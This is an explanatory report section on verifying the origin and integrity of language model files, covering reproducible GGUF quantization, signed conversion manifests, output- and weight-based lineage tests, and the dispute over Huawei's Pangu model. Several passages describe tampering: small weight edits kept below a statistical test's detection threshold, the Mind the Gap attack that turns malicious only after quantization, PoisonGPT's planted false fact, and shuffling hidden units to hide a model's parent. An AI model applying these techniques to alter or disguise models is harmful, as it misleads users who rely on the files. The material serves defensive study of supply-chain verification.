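The table shows how many tensors matched exactly. The three middle columns are for a computer with an ARM processor, the type in Apple's recent machines. The last column is for x86, the type in most servers. On x86, this version of llama.cpp rounds after each operation by default.

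| File | Tensors | ARM, using only the card's details | ARM, with the exact recipe | ARM, with recipe and rounding setting | x86, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 140 | 193 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 140 | 193 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 184 | 252 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 141 | 141 | 141 | 170 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 298 | 334 | 334 | 335 |
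| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 298 | 334 | 334 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

The researchers reproduced one of the eight files using only the details on the card. After they added the recipe and the rounding setting, they reproduced seven on x86 and five on ARM. The recipe was easier to find than the rounding setting, because a GGUF file's header lists the precision of every tensor. The publisher had departed from the standard Q4_K_M mixture for the newer models without mentioning it on the card.

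Two of the three failures on ARM were harmless. In each, a single tensor differed because the two types of processor encode a block of zeros differently, but both encodings represent the same weights. The third failure involved the four-bit Qwen2.5-7B, which was made with an older version of llama.cpp whose output also depends on which instructions the publisher's processor supported. None of the six combinations the researchers tried reproduced the published file.

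These matches cover only the weights. The rest of the file can't match exactly without some editing, because llama.cpp writes the importance matrix's path on the publisher's disk into the header. A user would also have to check the chat template separately, since the researchers took it from the published file.

The researchers used the same model and sample text as the publisher but could not exactly reproduce any of the importance matrix's 186 entries. The typical difference was about five parts in 100,000, yet using their own matrix instead of the publisher's changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the final file. A publisher who wants others to check a conversion therefore has to share the matrix itself.

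Seven passes out of eight is an encouraging result, but it comes from one unusually open publisher. A similar test also succeeded on an IBM Granite model that bartowski had converted. It is not known how many of the remaining repositories with an available source would pass.

### Why the converter's signature is not enough

A converter could sign the quantized file, which would show who made it but not whether the conversion was honest. The signature would be just as valid if the converter had secretly retrained the model first.

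A user could also accept a rebuilt file that is nearly the same as the published one, since computers can produce slightly different results even without tampering. The researchers tested this idea on a four-bit model with 1.5 billion weights. Rounding differences changed about 0.2% of the weights, mostly by very little. The smallest possible edit, changing a weight's stored number by one step, typically had an effect about 20 times larger. A statistical test based on this difference reliably caught random tampering once it affected 0.2% of the weights. Below that level, an attacker could still hide about two million edits.

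Carefully chosen edits were worse. The researchers changed only the weights for one word and kept each change too small for the test to detect. Given the prompt "the opposite of hot is", the edited model continued with "hot". The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried. An exact comparison would have detected even one of these changes.

### A signed manifest for conversions

The study proposes that whoever converts a model should sign a manifest, a list of everything that went into the conversion. For a four-bit copy of Northlab/Base, it would contain:

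- the hash of the full-precision source file
- the precision of every tensor
- the hash of the importance matrix
- the version of llama.cpp, the compiler, the processor type and the rounding setting
- the tokenizer, chat template and other components

Volunteers or companies could then repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a public log, so that nobody could quietly remove a report of a mismatch. Users would look up the result instead of repeating the conversion themselves. They would still have to trust that at least one of the people who repeated it was honest and competent, but would no longer have to trust the converter alone.

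Testing a random sample of a file's blocks takes fewer tests than checking the whole file, but the checker would normally still have to download all of the source weights to confirm their hash. If a file has N blocks, an attacker has altered m of them, and a checker tests k at random, the chance of finding at least one altered block is about 1 − e^(−km/N). A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If an attacker altered 100 of them, a checker would need to test about 810,000, or 3% of the file, to have a 95% chance of finding one. If only one block were altered, the checker would have to test nearly the whole file for the same chance.

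A program called ggufpacker already records the inputs of a conversion and repeats it on different machines. But none of the signing and documentation standards that the researchers examined requires a converter to identify the exact importance matrix, or to describe the build environment well enough for someone else to recreate it.

### Comparison with Debian

The proposal follows the example of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system whose developers have spent years making its software reproducible, so that anyone can rebuild a program from its source code and get the same bytes. According to figures cited in the study, more than 96% of the packages in one Debian release pass this test, even when the testers vary the conditions.

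That figure is not comparable with the zero for GGUF files, because Debian's testers rebuild the software and compare the results, while the survey of 198 repositories checked whether publishers had disclosed enough to attempt a rebuild. The closest equivalent for models is the result of seven files out of eight, but that sample is far too small to compare rates.

Model conversion also poses a different technical problem from building Debian packages, because two conversions of a model can differ in the weights themselves. Two builds of a Debian package often differ only in details such as the date or a folder name, which developers can standardise without affecting the program. Converters have to agree on a rounding method, or at least record which one they used. Debian similarly records the build environment for conditions that it can't standardise.

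Another advantage of Debian's approach is that experts can read a program's source code once someone has confirmed that the program matches it, whereas they can't read a model's source weights.

Repeating a conversion can't detect a hostile source model. In the Mind the Gap attack, an attacker prepares full-precision weights that behave normally and turn malicious only after quantization. The researchers tried this attack on a small model and could not get it to work, so their study doesn't show how easy it is. If it did work, an honest converter would unknowingly produce the malicious file, and everyone who repeated the conversion would report a perfect match.

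## Evidence of origin in the weights themselves

Repeating a conversion and checking a signature both depend on information that the publisher chose to provide. A company that wants to hide a model's parent won't provide it, and publishers declare a base model for only about 30% of the models on Hugging Face. Outsiders can still look for traces of the parent in the model itself by comparing its answers or weights with those of a suspected parent.

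Both kinds of test begin with a null hypothesis, an assumption that the models have no special relationship. The tester then calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as strong a resemblance if that assumption is true. A very small p-value is evidence that the models are related.

### Comparing outputs

Suppose Eastlab, a competitor, suspects that Northlab fine-tuned Eastlab's model and published the result as Northlab/Base. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test that Eastlab could run without seeing Northlab's weights:

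1. Choose random short prompts whose next token is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues it with "be".
2. Send every prompt to Northlab/Base, to Eastlab's model and to several unrelated models, called controls. Record the first token of each answer.
3. Calculate μ, the share of prompts on which Northlab/Base and Eastlab's model agree, and μᵢ, the share on which Northlab/Base and control i agree.
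4. For each control, test the null hypothesis that μ ≤ μᵢ. Conclude that Northlab/Base derives from Eastlab's model only if the test rejects this hypothesis for every control.

The test statistic is a z-score, which measures the gap between two shares relative to the gaps that chance would produce. With T prompts, the usual formula is z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T), where p is the average of the two shares. If Northlab/Base agrees with Eastlab's model on 52% of prompts and with the closest control on 45%, then with 100 prompts z is about 1.0, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 16% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, z is about 3.1, and that probability drops below 0.1%.

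Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, in one group with 1 to 4 billion weights and another with fewer than a billion. Here precision is the share of the test's accusations that were correct, and recall is the share of true parent-child pairs that it found:

| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
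|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Precision fell with more prompts, even though more prompts usually make a statistical test more reliable. The null hypothesis concerns similarity, not descent, so with enough prompts the test also picks up weak similarities between models that merely learned from similar data. Nikolić and colleagues set the chance of a false rejection at 5%, but this only limits how often luck is mistaken for similarity. The test can still wrongly suggest descent more than 5% of the time when models are similar for other reasons.

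These results come from a search in which the tester suspected no particular parent. When the tester named one suspected parent in advance, as Eastlab would, precision was close to 100%.

Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, it fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised models for medicine and programming. If Eastlab makes a coding model and uses only general chatbots as controls, any other coding model may look as if it was derived from Eastlab's.

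Nikolić and colleagues assumed that the publisher was not trying to defeat the test. Northlab could try to do so by adding noise to the model's answers or fine-tuning it heavily. The researchers left countermeasures to future work.

### Models behind a paid service

Because the output test needs only a model's answers, it also works on models that a company rents out without publishing the weights. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared 165 such services by how often each gave particular one-token answers. At the setting where the two error rates were equal, the method rejected 7.3% of true identity claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. That is accurate enough to check one suspected match, but comparing one model with the other 164 would produce about 12 false matches.

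It reports that answers from Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, were at a distance of 0.141 from those of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B. Two batches of answers from the same model were typically 0.140 apart. This is strong evidence that the two models are closely related, but comparing answers can't show how the relationship arose, and comparing weights would require Writer's files.

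Another method, from *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), measures how changing a question shifts the probabilities that a model gives to four possible answers. It chooses its questions by the size of the shift, and counts two models as similar if their probabilities shift in the same direction. The researchers consider this a useful signal for tracing a model's provenance in detail.

### Comparing weights

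If both sets of weights are public, Eastlab can run a much more sensitive test. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the null hypothesis that the two models' weights are statistically independent, which is true if each developer started training from separate random weights.

The test relies on a network's hidden units having no natural order. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of these units, which are small calculations whose results the model combines. Swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with the weights attached to each, does not change the model's answers. Ordinary training treats all the units alike, so there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to have similar units in the same positions. Fine-tuning, however, starts from the parent's weights and leaves the units where they are.

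For each layer, the test works as follows:

1. List the weights of every hidden unit in both models.
2. Pair each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the paired lists are as similar as possible overall.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation: r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units, and dᵢ is the difference between the positions of unit i and its partner.

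In a layer with five units, if each unit's best partner is in the same position, every dᵢ is zero and r is 1. If the partners of units 1 to 5 are in positions 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 26 and r is 1 − 156/120, or −0.3. Five units could all match in position by luck, but not thousands. The test turns each layer's correlation into a p-value and then combines the layers.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design as the 7-billion-weight Llama and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. Four models unrelated to Llama 2 had p-values between 0.16 and 0.60 when compared with it, while four of its descendants had p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷. One of those descendants, Llemma, had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Meta used for Llama 2. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company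 Mistral, to the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

Outputs were a poorer guide to origin than weights. By one measure, the answers of Code Llama differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the answers of two unrelated models did. This shows that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a lot while leaving clear traces in its weights. It doesn't refute Nikolić and colleagues' test, because Zhu and colleagues used a single distance measure without controls.

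To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design and data but different random starting weights. None of the tests gave a convincing sign of a relationship at any of four checkpoints, the last of which came after 18 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used to train Llama 2. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) supports the same reasoning with a different test. It reports that the random starting weights leave a mark that survives training, and that training two models on the same data in the same order does not give them the same mark.

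### Disguised and pruned models

Northlab could defeat the basic weight test in seconds by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. The model would behave exactly as before, but its units would no longer be in the same positions as Eastlab's.

Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version. In many language models, each hidden unit multiplies two intermediate results, one from a "gate" table and one from an "up" table. Anyone who shuffles one table has to shuffle the other in the same way, or the model stops working. The second version pairs units between the two models using the gate results, pairs them again using the up results, and checks whether the two pairings agree. In related models, the pairings agree regardless of how the units are ordered.

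This version has no mathematical guarantee, but on 141 unrelated pairs its scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. About one unrelated pair in 20 would therefore score below 0.05. Related pairs scored so low that a tester could set a far stricter threshold and still detect them.

In a harder trial, Zhu and colleagues replaced a block of hidden units in Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, with a new block twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the old one. They did this for each of the model's 32 layers in turn, and the test still detected the relationship in the retrained layer. But they changed only one layer at a time, and a company might retrain many. Zhu and colleagues also point out that nobody can list every possible way to disguise a model's origin.

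The second version also handles pruning, which means making a smaller model by removing parts of a larger one. Meta has said it made the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 by pruning the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The test matched the smaller model's layers to the layers of the larger model they probably came from. In the first layer, Meta appears to have kept 8,192 of 14,336 hidden units, taken from all over the layer.

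Neither version can show whether one model is the parent, child or sibling of another. They also can't detect distillation, because a model trained on another model's answers still started from its own random weights. If Eastlab suspected Northlab of training on the output of Eastlab's chatbot, it would need other evidence.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

On June 30, 2025, the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model it said it had developed itself. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

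In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-14B uses all of its weights for every token, while Pangu Pro MoE is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parts for each token. Developers can turn the first kind of model into the second by copying and rearranging its parts, which is known as upcycling. Yoon, Chun and colleagues thought Huawei had done this and then trained the model further.

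Their method is simple. Each layer has four tables of weights for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the tokens of a text to one another. For each table, they calculated the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the weights are spread. This gives four curves that show how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. They then calculated how closely each of Pangu's curves followed the matching curve for Qwen2.5-14B, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

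| Attention table | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Most of the correlations among the 12 models compared were between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves stayed nearly the same when one model was known to derive from another, as with a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba upcycled from its own Qwen-1.8B.

The accusers had a second argument, which TMTPost (2025) describes. Huawei's published code still contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

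Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on July 5 that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab also said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the usual standards, as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports. The copyright notice fits this account as well as the accusation, because a company can reuse a program without reusing weights. The group's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy survives.

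The correlation of 0.927 is hard to interpret. Yoon and colleagues call the probability of a coincidence "extremely low" but never calculate it, and 12 models are too few to show how often unrelated ones score that high. Correlations within the Qwen family alone reached 0.9. The method also reduces each table of millions of weights to one number, so all the attention tables in a 48-layer model become 192 numbers. Two smooth curves that both rise towards the last layer will correlate strongly even if the models are unrelated.

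In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tested this measure on more than 110 pairs of models. The measure often failed to distinguish independently trained models from models of different sizes in the same series, and the scores for the two groups overlapped around 0.92. This overlap would weaken 0.927 as evidence of shared origin if the figures were comparable, but they may not be, because Chen and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. They also accept that the measure gives high scores to models that share a base, the relationship HonestAGI alleged.

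Chen and colleagues' proposed replacement for this task is closer to the original than they suggest in their comparison. It takes the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each table. If the weights average about zero, as they usually do, this is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant, which does not affect a correlation. Any improvement probably comes mostly from including more of the model's tables.

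The accusers' evidence justifies suspicion but isn't conclusive. Matching individual hidden units, as Zhu and colleagues do, would be a far stronger test. Yoon and colleagues did not attempt it, although anyone with both sets of weights could.

### Clues in configuration files

A configuration file, like the copyright notice, is text that can reveal something about a model's past. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) used these files to fill in missing information about models on Hugging Face, drawing on a collection of 317,133.

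A popular loading library can't load a model without its configuration file, which gives the number of layers, the vocabulary size and other details the library needs to build an empty network before adding the weights. The file is therefore available even when the model card is blank. Ajibode and colleagues trained software to predict missing labels from each repository's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. The setting names are somewhat informative because developers tend to add and remove certain settings when they adapt a model. For instance, a quantized copy often gains quantization settings.

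The software predicted the type of model correctly in 97.7% of cases and its intended task in 91.3%. It also predicted the licence, the training library and the method of reuse, such as fine-tuning or merging. Filling in the predicted methods raised the number of traceable chains of models from 31,795 to 131,788. The software does not predict which model is the parent, so it would not have shown whether Pangu came from Qwen. Its licence predictions also deserve caution, since a licence is a legal choice that the network's design doesn't determine.

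A configuration file is much weaker evidence of origin than the weights because it mostly describes a model's design, which many unrelated models share. For example, the 21 models in the main experiment by Zhu and colleagues all have the same design, so their configurations would do little to distinguish related pairs from unrelated ones.

A model's configuration file is easy to edit. The file for a chatbot called rockchatbot contains a line naming microsoft/DialoGPT-small, a clue to its parent model. But the publisher could have deleted that line or named a different model without affecting how the chatbot works. To remove the parent's traces from the weights, a publisher would have to change the weights themselves, which could make the model worse.

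### Hostile edits to a genuine model

If the weights in N0rthlab/Base match Northlab's, the two models are related. The match doesn't identify the uploader, because an impostor's copy of Northlab's files would also match perfectly.

A copy with a small hostile edit should also test as a descendant of the original. PoisonGPT's makers changed one table of weights to plant a false fact. The hidden units in every other layer would still match those of the original, and the two models would nearly always give the same answer to random prompts. This is an inference from how the tests work, not an experimental result. Zhu and colleagues could, however, still detect a relationship after retraining a whole block of hidden units, a much larger change than PoisonGPT's.

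To recognise a model after heavy fine-tuning, a lineage test has to ignore changes to the weights, so it can't also detect tampering. It would pass both a faithful quantized copy and a secretly retrained one, so users still need to compare hashes or repeat the conversion.

### Lineage tests and signatures

Signatures and lineage tests have almost opposite strengths:

| | Output test | Weight test | Signature |
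|---|---|---|---|
| What the user needs | Answers from both models and from controls | Both sets of weights | The files, the signature and the signer's expected identity |
| Does the publisher have to cooperate? | No | No | Yes |
| Northlab fine-tuned Eastlab's model and hid it | Usually detects it | Detected every such case in the main experiment | Doesn't detect it |
| An impostor uploaded an exact copy of Northlab/Base | Doesn't detect it | Doesn't detect it | Detects it if the impostor adds their own signature, but not if they copy Northlab's |
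| An impostor uploaded a copy with a small hostile edit | Probably doesn't detect it | Probably doesn't detect it | Detects it, if the user insists on Northlab's signature |

A signature can also help show which of two related models came first, which the weight tests cannot do. If the weight test shows that Northlab's model and Eastlab's are related, each company can accuse the other of copying. If Eastlab signed its weights through Sigstore before Northlab released anything, the public log shows that Eastlab had them by the signing date. Northlab would then have to produce an earlier record or explain why a model it claims to have trained from scratch matches weights that Eastlab had already signed.
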